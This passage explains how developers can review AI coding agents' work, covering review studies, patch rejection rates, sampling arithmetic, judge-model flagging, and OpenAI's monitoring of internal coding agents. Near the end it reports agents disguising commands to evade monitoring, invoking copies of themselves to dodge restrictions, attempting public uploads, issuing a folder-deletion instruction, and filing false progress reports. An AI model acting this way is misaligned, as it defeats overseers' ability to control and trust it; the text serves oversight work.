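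A second model's written review may not help much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which such reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. Extra material can also slow a reviewer down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers who saw AI-written patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, partly because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when the software kept the patches collapsed. A developer who uses a second model's review might therefore open it only after looking at the riskiest files without it.

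*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found that many AI-generated pull requests get no human review, and that people who did get involved often steered the agent instead of inspecting its code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that when people reviewed AI-generated code, it took 11.8% more rounds of exchange than human-written code.

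### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

An experienced reviewer may reject a change even when its tests pass. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three open-source projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The main analysis counted only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

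The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, but would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere. Many were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A migration could pass every test and held-out check and still leave 40 copies of the same awkward workaround for the developer to maintain. Opening one ordinary module as well as the risky ones is worthwhile, because the agent probably converted most of the others the same way.

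The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate for agent patches may be lower today. The agents also could not revise their patches after feedback, which a human contributor would do. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches may change less over time, because it measures the reviewers. Maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, although they rated most of the human patches as nearly ready. A rejection without a stated reason therefore can't be treated as evidence of a fault.

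None of these studies had people review ten hours of an agent's work the next morning, so they provide no detection rate for that job. Developers might do worse than the participants in the Python experiment, because an overnight run produces far more code, and more complex code. They might also do better, because they know their own project and have an old version to compare with. They will also suffer the consequences of a mistake, whereas some participants took less care because the tasks felt unimportant.

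### How many changes to sample

Reading the riskiest files provides little information about the others. A random sample can, and its size depends on how rare a fault the developer wants to find. If a share f of a very large number of changes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen changes include none of the faulty ones is:

```
P(no faulty change in the sample) = (1 - f)^n

for f = 5%:   0.95^58 = 0.051     0.95^59 = 0.048
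```

If 5% of the overnight changes are faulty, a developer needs a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty change. If all 59 are sound, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the changes are faulty.

The migration has only 40 modules, so the formula for a large collection no longer applies. A fault rate of 5% means two bad modules, and the developer would have to open 31 of the 40 at random for a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Opening ten would give a 44% chance.

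Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 40% of them, close to the rate Dissanayake and colleagues measured, each randomly chosen change from the large collection has a 2% chance of revealing a fault, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 149 changes. Random sampling is therefore better suited to judging an agent's record over several months than to approving a single night's work. For one migration, a script that compares the output of all 40 modules is likely to find more faults in less time.

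### Many runs and a model that sorts them

The risk of a misleading report also grows with the number of reports. If 1.8% of sessions contain a severe false report, as Transluce found in one collection, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 sessions is:

```
1 - 0.982^20 = 0.30
```

A developer who runs one session every working night would therefore have about a 30% chance of getting a severe false report within a month. This estimate assumes that sessions are independent, but real ones are not, because the same model works on the same project under similar instructions. Suppose that one project in ten has a rate of 18% and the others have a rate of zero. The average is still 1.8%, but that one project is almost certain to have a severe false report within 20 sessions. Longer sessions also contain more claims that could be false, so the rate for overnight runs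 may be higher.

A team with hundreds of runs can have a model read all the transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to people. Advani's text classifiers could do similar sorting more cheaply when the runs are much alike. Without such a tool, the volume quickly becomes unmanageable. Semafor reported that three outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had roughly 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long.

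Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs are bad, and a judge model flags all of the bad runs and 2.5% of the good ones. Ghosh measured about the same false alarm rate on programming puzzles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Good runs | 24.5 | 955.5 | 980 |

Of the 44.5 flags, 20 are correct, or 45%. Most flags are false alarms because good runs outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. The judge is still very useful because it cuts the reading from 1,000 transcripts to about 45. But reviewers who assume a flagged run is bad will be wrong more than half the time, and those who get used to false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags.

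It is also optimistic to assume that the judge catches every bad run. If it caught 80%, four bad runs would remain among the about 960 it passed. A reviewer would have to read more than half of the passed runs, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one bad run. A more practical way to measure the judge is to slip in transcripts of known bad runs and count how many it flags.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own employees' coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed sessions afterwards and could see the full conversation, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. It had found agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported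 no case of sabotage or scheming.

In one case, an automated loop repeatedly sent a model requests for the time. After hundreds of these requests, the model began replying with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI regarded this as extreme confusion more than a serious attack. Nobody was reading the conversation live, so a check of only the loop's final output could easily have missed these instructions.

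OpenAI compared the monitor's findings with problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of those and some others. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the comparison can't show how much both the employees and the monitor missed. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, later found gaps in the system's coverage.

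The monitor looks for misconduct, so it may miss honest mistakes. If an agent misunderstood the new library and dropped the tax from every invoice, its transcript might contain nothing suspicious. The developer would still need to run an invoice for 100 through the new service and check whether the total comes to 120.
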